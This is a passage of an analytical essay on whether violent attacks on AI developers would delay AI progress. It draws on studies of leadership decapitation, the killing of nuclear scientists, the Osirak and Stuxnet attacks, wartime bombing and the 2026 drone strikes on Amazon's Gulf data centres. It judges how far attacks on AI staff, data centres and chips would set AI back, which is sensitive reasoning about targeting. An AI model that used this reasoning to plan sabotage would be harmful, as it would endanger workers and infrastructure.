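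It has fared worse than that, losing much of its ability to operate within eighteen months, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. The article attributes this more to structural weaknesses than to Israeli skill. Both the group and Hamas also lost far more than their leaders. Israel had killed more than 17,000 Hamas fighters by January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Nobody can say how much of either group's decline came from losing its leader. Even Israel's International Institute for Counter-Terrorism asks whether killing Ismail Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political wing, brought Israel any closer to its goals against Hamas.

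A later statistical study by Daniel Milton and Price supports Price's earlier result. It found that successful strikes on leaders make a group 373% more likely to end eventually, according to ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. That is 4.7 times as likely as before, which is within Price's earlier range. The figure probably refers to the yearly risk, since most groups end eventually and a probability cannot exceed 100%. ICCT adds that terrorist groups, like companies and political parties, can take steps to protect themselves from such losses.

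Iran quickly replaced the leaders it lost in the 2026 war. On 28 February Israel, with American intelligence, killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026) reports that the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the defence minister and the army's chief of staff died with him. Just over a week later, a council of clerics appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran replaced other officials just as quickly and kept fighting until the two sides agreed in June to halt the war, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026).

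IEP@BU's *Decapitation Without Collapse* attributes this resilience to Iran's many overlapping centres of power. Khamenei was also 86, and the government had been preparing for his succession since its war with Israel the previous June. Iran still changed, however. Vatanka (2026) argues in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* that the growing power of the Revolutionary Guards mattered more than the succession itself. Brian O'Neill, a former senior CIA officer, writes in the Miami Herald's *The war in Iran* that the new leadership is even more hostile to the United States. He concludes that decapitation can disrupt an organisation but rarely makes it collapse.

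### Do the findings apply to AI companies?

Price's theory implies that companies should cope better than terrorist groups with losing a leader. He argues that terrorist groups depend on their leaders because the groups are violent, secretive and devoted to a cause. Their leaders avoid keeping records that the police could find, and hesitate to train deputies who might overthrow them. A company keeps records and has deputies. Its board can also pay enough to attract a successor and appoint one openly, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed Altman. Price also cites research finding that company leaders affected performance less than scholars expected, partly because markets, regulations and a firm's own structure limit what a chief executive can do.

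But Price's data contain no companies, so they cannot show how large the difference is. His distinction between profit and a cause is also less clear than it seems. Some terrorist groups pay their recruits, as Jordan points out, and some AI researchers choose an employer for its mission as well as its salary.

The studies also measure the wrong thing for the futility argument. They track whether a group survives, usually in years, and Price counts a group as ended only after two years without an attack. Leading AI developers are weeks or months apart. If a company lost its leader and fell six months behind, a study of this kind would count it as having survived and miss the delay. If the company closed and its staff continued their work at a rival, the study would count it as ended, even though AI as a whole had lost little.

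The drug trade is a closer comparison in this respect, because researchers can study the whole trade as well as single cartels. Cartels are violent and secretive, but they exist to make money and have competitors. When Colombian forces killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993, the cocaine industry did not suffer catastrophic damage. A 2010 US customs report, cited by Price, found that removing key cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. In February 2026 Mexican forces killed the head of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, and O'Neill reports that its main operations and networks remain largely intact.

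This supports the idea that competition keeps an industry going when it loses a leader. It is weaker evidence about progress, because frontier AI developers have to find new methods, whereas traffickers can keep up their output by repeating a process they already know, even if nobody left could improve it.

Companies also differ from armed groups in ways that make the overall effect hard to predict. They can call on the police and the courts, raise money openly and hire from the whole labour market. But office workers have not accepted danger as members of an armed group have, and Price thinks this acceptance binds members together. The statistics therefore cannot show how many employees would carry on after an attack. They also do not cover private attackers. Governments with armies and intelligence services carried out most of the removals in these studies, often during long wars.

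A defender of the futility argument could cite Jordan's 17% and an opponent could cite Price's 6.7, but neither figure measures how long sabotage would delay AI. The futility argument cannot rest on this research alone, because the results are too mixed and armed groups are too unlike companies.

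## Did attacks on scientists and plants stop nuclear programmes?

Nuclear weapons programmes resemble AI development more than armed groups do, because they employ scientists, need scarce equipment and make technical progress that outsiders can partly measure. They should also be easier to slow down than commercial AI. A secret programme belongs to one government, which has to find its own specialists, often under sanctions, and no competitor finishes the work if it fails. Commercial AI has several leading developers, and researchers move between them.

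AI has redundancy that nuclear programmes lacked, so if attacks barely delayed those programmes, they would be unlikely to delay AI for long. Evidence that attacks delayed nuclear programmes by years would be less informative, because AI could still escape such delays.

### Attacks on scientists

*The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, by Jordan and Whitlark, has the widest collection of cases (Jordan also wrote the sceptical studies of armed groups). It covers nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state targeted scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. These include captures, threats and injuries as well as killings, so the total is much higher than the number of deaths. The earliest cases come from the race between Allied and Soviet forces to capture German scientists, whose skills both sides also wanted for themselves.

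At least four countries, the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union, have targeted scientists in nine national programmes. Since 1950 the victims have most often worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that losing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more. They point out that Iran may have thousands of other scientists and that the public may come to see the dead as martyrs. Their conclusion rests on their judgement of the cases, and they give no average delay.

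Tobey (2012), a former official of the US National Security Council, also expected a delay rather than a halt. He wrote *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* after attacks had killed or injured five people connected with Iran's programme. He called the possible advantages of such attacks "modest at best", because a weapons programme involves hundreds of key people, but allowed that killings might discourage others from joining.

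Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security*, returned to Tobey's argument after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's weapons work, was shot dead. Krzyzaniak doubted that the death would frighten many scientists away, since they had known the risk for a decade. He also thought it highly unlikely that Iran would carry out its parliament's threat to withdraw inspectors' extra access to its sites. Iran withdrew that access three months later, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level so far.

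Those steps show that the programme as a whole did not stall, but they are weak evidence about the effect of losing Fakhrizadeh. Iran was also reacting to American sanctions and to an explosion at its main enrichment plant. Enrichment, which produces the material for a bomb, was also not Fakhrizadeh's speciality. His loss was most likely to slow the design of the weapon itself, which American intelligence agencies say Iran halted in 2003 and which outsiders cannot easily observe.

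### Were some of them irreplaceable?

Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, during a 12-day war with Iran. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, makes the best case that this did lasting damage. The institute is a Washington think tank run by the former UN nuclear inspector David Albright. It counts six earlier killings of people linked to weapons work and accepts that Iran could manage those losses, but thinks the losses of 2025 will be much harder to recover from.

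Israel named eleven of the dead. At least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, the secret weapons programme that Iran closed in 2003, and six had become senior managers in the organisation that succeeded it. They therefore had both technical skill and experience of running such a project. The institute suspects that, because of secrecy, only a few people fully understood the work and how its parts fitted together. New recruits would know less and fear for their lives. The institute also argues that knowledge can be forgotten, lost or suppressed, contrary to the common remark that it cannot be destroyed. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument about tacit knowledge.

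The institute's own evidence also suggests some redundancy. Ten of the eleven scientists held university posts, and the institute describes the universities as a pool of potential recruits for the secret programme. The scientists' average age was 60, and an expert cited in PBS's *Strike on Iran* observed that Israel had targeted older scientists, although Iran had spent a decade or more training others. In 2003, leaders of the Amad Plan agreed to document their past work and keep their good staff so that the work could resume. Israel says it destroyed a copy of the programme's records in 2025, but other copies may exist.

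The death toll is also a poor guide to how much skill was lost. The institute identified 19 people but found no evidence linking eight of them to the weapons organisations. One of the eight was the wife of a scientist, and another was an AI expert who may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

Iranian officials played down the damage. One claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of a university that had lost five was more candid, saying that filling the gap would take time but that others could do it. *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, says that losing tacit knowledge can have a profound effect on a weapons programme. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, also from CSIS, says that Iran should be able to replace its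 lost experts over time.

Some historical evidence supports the institute. In *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* (Wellerstein, 2012), a historian of nuclear weapons thinks the United States would probably not have had an atomic bomb by August 1945 if three leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build it, had died in 1943 or 1944. These scientists knew a great deal that nobody had written down, and they kept up the morale of thousands of people. The general in charge gave bodyguards to about half a dozen scientists, so he evidently also thought some people were hard to replace. Wellerstein adds that, at the start of the project, others might have done as well in the three scientists' places.

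Wellerstein presents this as a thought experiment, but it is still a good reason to doubt that no individual ever matters to a large project. However, the delay he has in mind is months, perhaps longer, and it affects the only project that was anywhere near a bomb. He also argues that an organisation's structure matters more than its size. A project in which everything passes through a few people can suffer badly from one loss, even if it employs thousands, while a network with many independent connections can work around it. Wellerstein doubts the usual argument that such killings are futile, but he still opposes them because other countries would probably copy them.

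### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt it, and for many years people cited the raid as proof that an attack can stop a nuclear programme.

Documents and interviews that became available after the 2003 invasion of Iraq support a different account. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises the research, describes Iraq's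 effort before the raid as drifting, with only inconsistent political support. The reactor was also poorly suited to making weapons material.

Other sources agree that the programme changed direction and grew. According to *Osirak Revisited* (2005), the Duelfer Report says that the loss of the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue more clandestine uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s. The report contains the findings of the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the invasion. A widely quoted estimate is that the programme grew from 400 to 7,000 scientists and technicians, and from $400 million to $10 billion.

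How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Iraq would have used it to build a bomb by 1986, the raid gained at least four years, because Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991. But inspectors might well have noticed an attempt to make plutonium, and France could then have cut off the fuel. In that case, the reactor would never have led to a bomb, so the raid gained no time and may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

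Historians can document how the programme grew after the raid, but they cannot observe how it would have developed without the raid. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam Hussein another reason to want nuclear weapons. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a 2004 thesis, argues that the raid both devastated the existing programme and hardened Saddam's desire for a bomb. Defeat in 1991 and the years of inspections that followed finally ended Iraq's effort.

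Syria is a better example of a programme that did not recover. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and nobody has found evidence that Syria built another. Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor, and it fell into civil war four years after the attack. This suggests that an attack can help end a programme with almost no redundancy, although the war makes it impossible to know whether Syria would have tried again. By contrast, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that in states with advanced nuclear skills, an attack may halt the work for a time but drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

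### The Stuxnet malware

Stuxnet was malware that reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It is thought to have damaged centrifuges there, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2009 and 2010. Journalists and researchers generally attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted it.

In late 2010 Albright's institute estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a ninth of those installed at the plant. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US government had internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Experts inside and outside the government doubted the estimate, because enrichment had recovered steadily.

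Figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, help to explain the disagreement. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010, and did not pass its old level until around the beginning of 2011. By this measure Iran lost about a year and a half. But the plant made more enriched uranium each month in 2010 than in 2009, because each working centrifuge was producing more. It is hard to find any delay in output, although it might have risen faster without the malware.

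Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2013, around twice as many as before the Stuxnet attack. The loss of 1,000 machines therefore mattered less as the total grew, just as a one-time loss of chips would if manufacturers kept delivering new ones. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence that Stuxnet did serious damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggested that the operation may on balance have helped Iran.

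The dispute is hard to settle because centrifuges also break down for ordinary reasons, and Iran's early models were unreliable. An estimate of an 18-month delay assumes that Iran would otherwise have expanded smoothly. The public figures support at most a temporary setback followed by rapid growth.

### Iran since June 2025

The attacks of June 2025 did much more physical damage than Stuxnet. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to a Reuters report of May 2026 by Slattery, Landay and Banco. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran has said the damage stopped it from enriching uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war that killed more scientists and damaged university departments.

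Damage to the plants did not remove everything Iran would need for a bomb. Before the first attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while weapons need roughly 90%. The IAEA calculates that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Much of the stock probably survived, but what happened to it remains uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

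Iran may also have another enrichment plant. It declared one to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day before the first war began, and inspectors have never seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Satellite images show that Iran kept digging at a new underground site after the first attacks, and CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* finds that construction there increased in 2026.

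Before the attacks of June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, so the attacks added about six months. Slattery and colleagues found that the estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of the second war. This was partly because American strikes in that war had concentrated on conventional forces. Analysts also suggested that few important nuclear targets remained that anyone could safely destroy.

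Other estimates are much longer. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated a setback of "many years" after June 2025, and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed. The independent analysts James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis thought about a year was more likely. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), by a military commentator for the Israeli news site Ynet, put the delay at three to five years. Nicole Grajewski, an Iran nuclear specialist, told CNN during the second war that Iran could build a weapon within one to two years if the fighting stopped. Salem and Shalev, in *Before winding down the war*, quote her as calling it "just a matter of political will".

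Part of the gap between the estimates may arise because they measure different things. Iran could make a first, simple bomb using uranium it already has, so the ruined plants matter less for that. Restoring the large enrichment industry it had in early 2025 would take far longer. An attack can therefore set an industry back by years while adding only months to the time needed for one weapon. The people making the estimates also have different interests, and governments that ordered the attacks have reason to call them successful.

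The effect of losing the scientists is the least certain part. Albright told Reuters that the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, an effect that forecasts of when Iran could have a bomb can miss. In May 2026 his institute concluded that the two wars had seriously disrupted weapons design and development (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). But the institute suspected that one of the sites attacked in 2026 had been key to Iran's efforts to recover after June 2025, The Jerusalem Post reported. If that is right, Iran had begun to rebuild within months of losing its most experienced people, though nobody knows how well the new work was going.

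The attacks also seem to have strengthened the wish for a bomb among some Iranians. Ynet's *'Dead men walking'* reports that the brother of one of the dead scientists urged the government to leave the treaty that forbids Iran to build nuclear weapons, and that surviving scientists have gone into hiding. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* argues that the strategic case for a bomb has grown stronger. Iran still denies wanting one, and angry demands do not show that the government has decided to build one.

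The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that, by 19 November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Outsiders can see ruined buildings from space but cannot count working centrifuges or test the skills of the people who remain. The damage to the plants is well established, but the delay it caused could be anything from a few months to several years.

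### How much of this applies to AI?

The attackers in these cases were states with air forces and intelligence services, and they could attack again when a programme recovered. Iran's programme has faced killings, malware and bombing at intervals for more than 15 years. It had no bomb at the end of 2026, and repeated attacks may be part of the reason, together with sanctions, diplomacy and Iran's own caution. No single attack stopped the programme, and only a state could keep up such a campaign.

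Any time Iran loses delays an Iranian bomb, because nobody else is building one for it. AI has many parallel programmes, so if an attack set one leading developer back by two years (the longest delay American officials claimed for Stuxnet), AI as a whole would lose at most about three months, provided the nearest rivals kept up their pace. The institute's argument about lost expertise is also weaker for commercial AI, because staff at several companies know most of what staff at any one company know.

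The nuclear cases give weaker support to the futility argument on the question of motive. Governments that felt threatened often became more determined, and they could order the work to continue regardless of the consequences. An AI company needs investors and employees who are free to leave, so the resolve of Iraq or Iran does not show that a company would persist as they did.

AI development would also become more like a nuclear programme if a government gathered its country's AI researchers and chips into one secret project. Fewer people would know how the whole system worked, and no domestic competitor would be ready to take over. A rival state's sabotage could delay the project longer than it could delay today's industry, although developers in other countries would still limit the delay to AI as a whole.

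## How quickly do industries recover from damage?

The futility argument requires the industry to recover from damage, but not every damaged site. Site recovery means that one damaged facility returns to service, and sector recovery means that a whole industry's output returns to normal. Iran had few enrichment plants and nobody else was enriching uranium for it, so it needed its own plants back. In an industry with many producers, total output can recover while one site is still out of service.

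After an industry is damaged, buyers draw on their stocks, producers with spare capacity run their machines for longer, and engineers substitute other parts for the missing ones. Firms move surviving machines to other buildings and eventually rebuild. Stocks help immediately but run out, and a new factory may take years to open.

Ordinary growth also makes up for losses, much faster in some industries than in others. An industry that lost 30% of its capacity, repaired nothing and grew by 4% a year would need about nine years to return to its old level. At the recent growth rate of AI computing capacity, the same recovery would take between four and five months.

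An industry that regains its old level of output may still be behind where it would have been without the damage. If its output would have doubled in a year but instead ends the year where it began, the industry has lost a year of growth.

### German factories in the Second World War

The most thorough study of damaged industry is the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945). The American government set up the Survey in November 1944, with places for about 1,150 people, to find out what bombing had done to Germany. Its investigators inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned nearly all the surviving political and military leaders. They also collected production records, so they could compare output before and after particular raids.

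Factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings, which most machines with moving parts need. American bombers first attacked them on 17 August 1943, and in September the factories made only 35% as many bearings as before. A second raid in October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost so many aircraft that they did not return for four months. Many machines had survived inside the ruined buildings. The German government gave one official unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and firms drew on large stocks and spread production over more places.

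By autumn 1944, about a year after the first raid, bearing production was back at its old level despite further attacks. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production in the meantime. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) cites the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that Germany had had more than enough bearings before the raids, so it could save the remaining ones for weapons and economise elsewhere. The slow recovery did little harm in this case because the users of bearings adapted faster than the makers recovered.

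Aircraft production recovered sooner. Monthly deliveries of Germany's standard single-engined fighter fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December, partly because of the raids and partly because bad weather delayed test flights. In late February 1944 the Allies began a much heavier series of attacks, which hit every known aircraft plant in Germany within weeks. The German air force still accepted more aircraft in March than in January. In all of 1944 it reportedly accepted 39,807, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before any attacks on the plants.

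The Survey attributes this partly to spare capacity. Much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war and had more machinery than it used. After the February raids, a new government staff took over aircraft production, reorganised badly run firms, reduced the number of models and divided the work among many small sites. John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, later wrote in Outlook India that the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft factories had been "sadly useless".

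The production figures may overstate the recovery. The new staff may have sacrificed quality and spare parts to raise the number of finished aircraft, and the Survey could not establish what had happened to many of the fighters that Germany claimed to have built. Harrison and Voth add that the official index of war production, which tripled between early 1941 and summer 1944, was meant to glorify the armaments minister, Albert Speer. They still consider much of the increase real.

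Output could also grow and still fall short of what Germany would have produced without the bombing. To measure the shortfall, a British team compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that were almost untouched. Between April 1943 and June 1944, output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns finished 13.7% behind the others. Their war production was only 6% behind, because the authorities shifted most of the loss onto civilian goods. These figures leave out any effect that spread from the bombed towns to the rest of the economy, so the true loss may have been larger.

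Adaptation also used up materials and reduced output. Germany relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, which took more than 70% of its available construction materials. Small, scattered factories were less efficient and needed larger stocks, since they depended on deliveries from one another. German sources estimated that the country lost up to half of its potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters between summer 1943 and early 1944 because of dispersal alone.

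An industry can therefore set production records while running behind schedule. Likewise, if an AI developer lost a data centre and its next model beat the previous one, the loss might still have delayed that model by months or made it worse than it would otherwise have been.

British cities recovered faster from lighter attacks. Harrison and Voth report that electricity use, a rough measure of economic activity, fell by 10 to 25% after German raids in 1940 and 1941. It returned to normal within ten days in nearly every city. Coventry, the exception, took six weeks.

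### Why German fuel production did not recover

Germany made most of its fuel in a small number of synthetic plants. They produced an average of 316,000 tons a month before the Allies began to attack them in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September, 95% below the average before the attacks. It rose a little at the end of the year but never came close to its old level.

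The Germans repaired these plants as energetically as the others, assigning as many as 350,000 people to the work. The largest plant was partly running again about ten days after the first raid. But the bombers returned 22 times in a year, soon undoing each repair, and the plant ran at an average of 9% of its capacity.

Germany also lacked most of the other means of recovery. Fuel had been scarce throughout the war, so there was no surplus, and the armed forces used up nearly all their stocks in about six months. The plants were too large and complex to be divided among many small sites, as aircraft factories had been.

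The Allies could keep attacking because they had largely defeated the German air force by spring 1944. They had up to 1.3 million people in their combat air commands at one time and lost almost 159,000 airmen during the war in Europe. Even so, Harrison and Voth find that bombing reduced German war production by at most a few percentage points until late 1944. They conclude that bombing succeeded economically only in combination with the blockade and Germany's defeats on several fronts.

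A campaign on that scale has no private equivalent. It is also a poor guide to what one state could do to another in peacetime, because the Allies were already at war and didn't have to worry about starting one.

The German evidence is less useful for judging whether people would keep working after an attack, partly because workers in a police state had little choice. The Survey found that most Germans wanted the war to end but that most workers kept working, although absenteeism rose late in the war. Later research that Harrison and Voth cite suggests that bombing damaged morale more than the Survey concluded.

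### Japanese cities after the war

American bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and about two-thirds of the cities' productive capacity. Unlike the German raids, the attacks then stopped for good, so researchers can track the cities over the next two decades.

Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities to test whether a large enough shock could permanently change a city's position, for example because its factories and workers had settled elsewhere and had no reason to return. They found no sign of this. The typical city regained its population, its share of the country's manufacturing and even its previous mix of industries.

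In earlier work, summarised in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, the same economists found that city populations took about two decades to return to their pre-war trends. They compared each city's growth after the war with its loss during the war, both relative to other cities. The ratio would be 1 if a city regained everything it had lost and 0 if it regained nothing. After allowing for pre-war growth, they estimated a ratio of 0.76 by 1960 and 1.03 by 1965. Government money for reconstruction explained very little of the recovery.

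Later studies are more mixed. According to Broadstreet, West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities did not follow the same pattern. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi found that Hiroshima's old layout, with the busiest districts in the centre, had returned within five years of the atomic bomb. Their mathematical model of the city also allows an outcome in which the centre never recovers, because people and firms want to be near each other and will return only if they expect others to.

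This matters for the premise that others will carry on, because investors also watch one another. They can put money into a damaged place with good prospects simply because they expect others to, and they may not rebuild a place they have given up on, even though they could afford to.

However, the studies compare cities with each other, so they do not show how long the war held back Japanese industry as a whole. They also track recovery over decades, and a data centre that reopened after 15 years would not help an AI developer whose rivals are months behind.

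### Earthquakes, an attack on oil processing, and floods

Peacetime disasters are closer to a single act of sabotage, because the damage stops and repairs can begin. Recovery has taken from a few days to about a year.

On 21 September 1999 an earthquake killed about 2,400 people in Taiwan and halted most of the island's chip production. The factories lost power but stayed standing, and most were close to normal output within about two weeks. Chipmakers then strengthened their buildings and procedures. When another strong earthquake struck on 3 April 2024, TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, evacuated some of its factories. By its own account, more than 70% of its equipment was running again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. The company scrapped some half-finished chips and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, or 0.5% of a quarter's revenue.

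These recoveries were quick because most of the equipment survived. They show how well the industry copes with an interruption, but not how it would cope with losing a factory that takes years to replace.

An attack on Saudi oil processing facilities on 14 September 2019 did more physical damage. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. The attack stopped production of 5.7 million barrels a day, more than half of Saudi output and over 5% of the world's. The price of oil rose by nearly 15% on the next trading day.

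The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, kept supplying customers from its stocks while it made repairs. Oil cost about the same at the end of the month as it had before the attack, and in early October the Saudi energy minister said that production had fully recovered. The United States had authorised use of its emergency reserves but did not need them. For buyers, the sector recovered almost immediately, even though engineers still had work to do on the damaged sites.

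Floods in Thailand in October 2011 caused a much longer shortage. Thailand had made about 40% of the world's hard disk drives in the first half of that year, and IDC, a market research firm, estimated that the floods disrupted about a quarter or more of world production. The table shows how many drives manufacturers shipped before and after the floods, using figures from Evertiq's *Thailand Flooding helps Seagate move into first place* and the trade magazine TWICE.

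| Manufacturer | July to September 2011 | October to December 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Digital | 57.8 million | 28.5 million | −51% |
| Seagate | 50.8 million | 46.9 million | −8% |
| All others | 66.6 million | 47.9 million | −28% |
| Whole industry | 175.2 million | 123.3 million | −30% |

When Western Digital's factories flooded, Seagate overtook it as the largest manufacturer, even though Seagate also shipped fewer drives than before. Seagate's Thai factories were still running, but it struggled to get components because other companies' plants had flooded too. Counting manufacturers would have overstated the industry's redundancy, since competing firms can depend on the same suppliers.

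Stocks of hard drives eased the shortage but did not prevent it. *Event*, a case study by the UN trade body UNCTAD, reports that computer makers usually held four to six weeks' worth of drives. With five weeks' stock, a company could cover a 30% shortfall for about 17 weeks. Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012) reports that the average price still rose from $51 to $66 within one quarter. This was probably because buyers expected the shortage to last and competed for the remaining drives.

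Some buyers suffered much less than others. IDC expected little trouble for makers of servers and storage systems, who needed only 7 to 8% of all drives and bought the more profitable kinds, whose production manufacturers would restore first. The richest AI developers would probably have a similar advantage in a shortage of chips.

Thai hard-disk production took about a year to recover fully from the 2011 floods. Western Digital stopped making one essential component on 10 October 2011 and did not resume until January 2012. In *WD announces Q2 results and progress in flood recovery*, the company forecast that it would regain its old capacity between July and September 2012. That October, SupplyChainBrain reported in *It's Taken a Full Year, But Hard-Disk Production Back to Full Strength* (2012) that Thai production had recovered.

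Prices took longer to return to normal. In June 2012 the research firm IHS did not expect them to fall to their earlier level until 2014. Both the floods and two large mergers contributed to this. The mergers had left Western Digital and Seagate with 85% of the market, which IHS thought gave them more power to keep prices high (Supply Chain HQ, 2012).

### Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates

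The closest case to an attack on AI infrastructure is the damage that Iran did to Amazon's data centres in 2026. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into several availability zones with separate buildings and equipment. If one zone fails, customers with copies of their systems in another can carry on.

In early March, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said that Amazon supported the American military. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline.

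Six months later, on 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data or other resources that existed only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two Emirati zones. Amazon promised more news about the Emirates in the coming months and about Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for reopening either.

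Amazon had planned for the loss of a zone, but said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its design could withstand. Separate zones protect customers well against a fire or a broken generator, which rarely affects more than one zone, but much less well against a war, which can endanger every zone in a small country at once. Rival AI developers on different continents are less likely to be damaged at the same time.

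Most customers had already restored backups or copied data they could still reach, and resumed work in other regions, when Amazon made its announcement. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon told the remaining customers to do the same. Customers whose only copy was in Bahrain or the lost Emirati zone could not, because their data was gone for good.

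Amazon's business as a whole kept growing. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that its cloud revenue reached $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the strikes. The company planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, or about $600 million a day, mostly on new infrastructure. A few weeks before it gave up on the lost data in Bahrain, it announced a new $6 billion data centre campus in the United States, equal to about ten days of its capital spending.

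The Gulf may recover more slowly than Amazon. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a very large data centre complex planned in the Emirates. By September, more than a year after the announcement, it had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. The delay may have causes other than the danger of building there. But if companies do decide the region is too dangerous, they could build elsewhere, and the world's computing power would keep growing even if the Gulf did not recover.

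The damaged sites ran general cloud services, so they offer little direct evidence about frontier training. Moving a company's website or accounts to another region takes fairly little computing power. A large training run needs far more chips, all working closely together, and its owner could not easily find that many free. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is.

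Lost data would be a smaller problem for a careful developer. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training so that a fault does not force them to start again. If a recent copy survived at another site, the developer would lose only the work done since it was saved and the time needed to find other chips. A developer that kept every copy in one place could lose months of work, just as some of Amazon's customers lost their records.

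### When is recovery slow?

The slowest recoveries had different causes. German fuel plants suffered new damage faster than workers could repair them, and Germany had neither large fuel stocks nor idle plants to make up for the lost output. Thai disk production took a year to recover because the flood reached specialised equipment and suppliers that several manufacturers shared. Bahrain's data centres were still in a war zone, so Amazon had little reason to return quickly. Takeda and Yamagishi's model suggests that recovery can fail in other places because nobody expects anyone else to return.

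Frontier AI has some of these weaknesses. AI chips were scarce in 2026, so few were idle. Hardly anyone keeps large stocks of advanced chips, because they lose value quickly as better ones appear. Germany's aircraft industry had unused machines and ran single shifts, so it had much more room to adapt.

AI's leading developers also use data centres in many places, and total computing power is growing fast enough to make up for small losses quickly. None of the damaged industries had these advantages to the same degree. Amazon may never restore what it lost in Bahrain, but the region was a small part of a business that is still expanding.

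## Does the argument survive its main objections?

The futility argument faces three objections even if AI would recover quickly from the loss of one firm or site. It seems to count against lawful restraint as well as attacks. Short delays may be worth more than it assumes. The argument also seems to imply that violence is acceptable wherever it would work.

### Does the argument prove too much?

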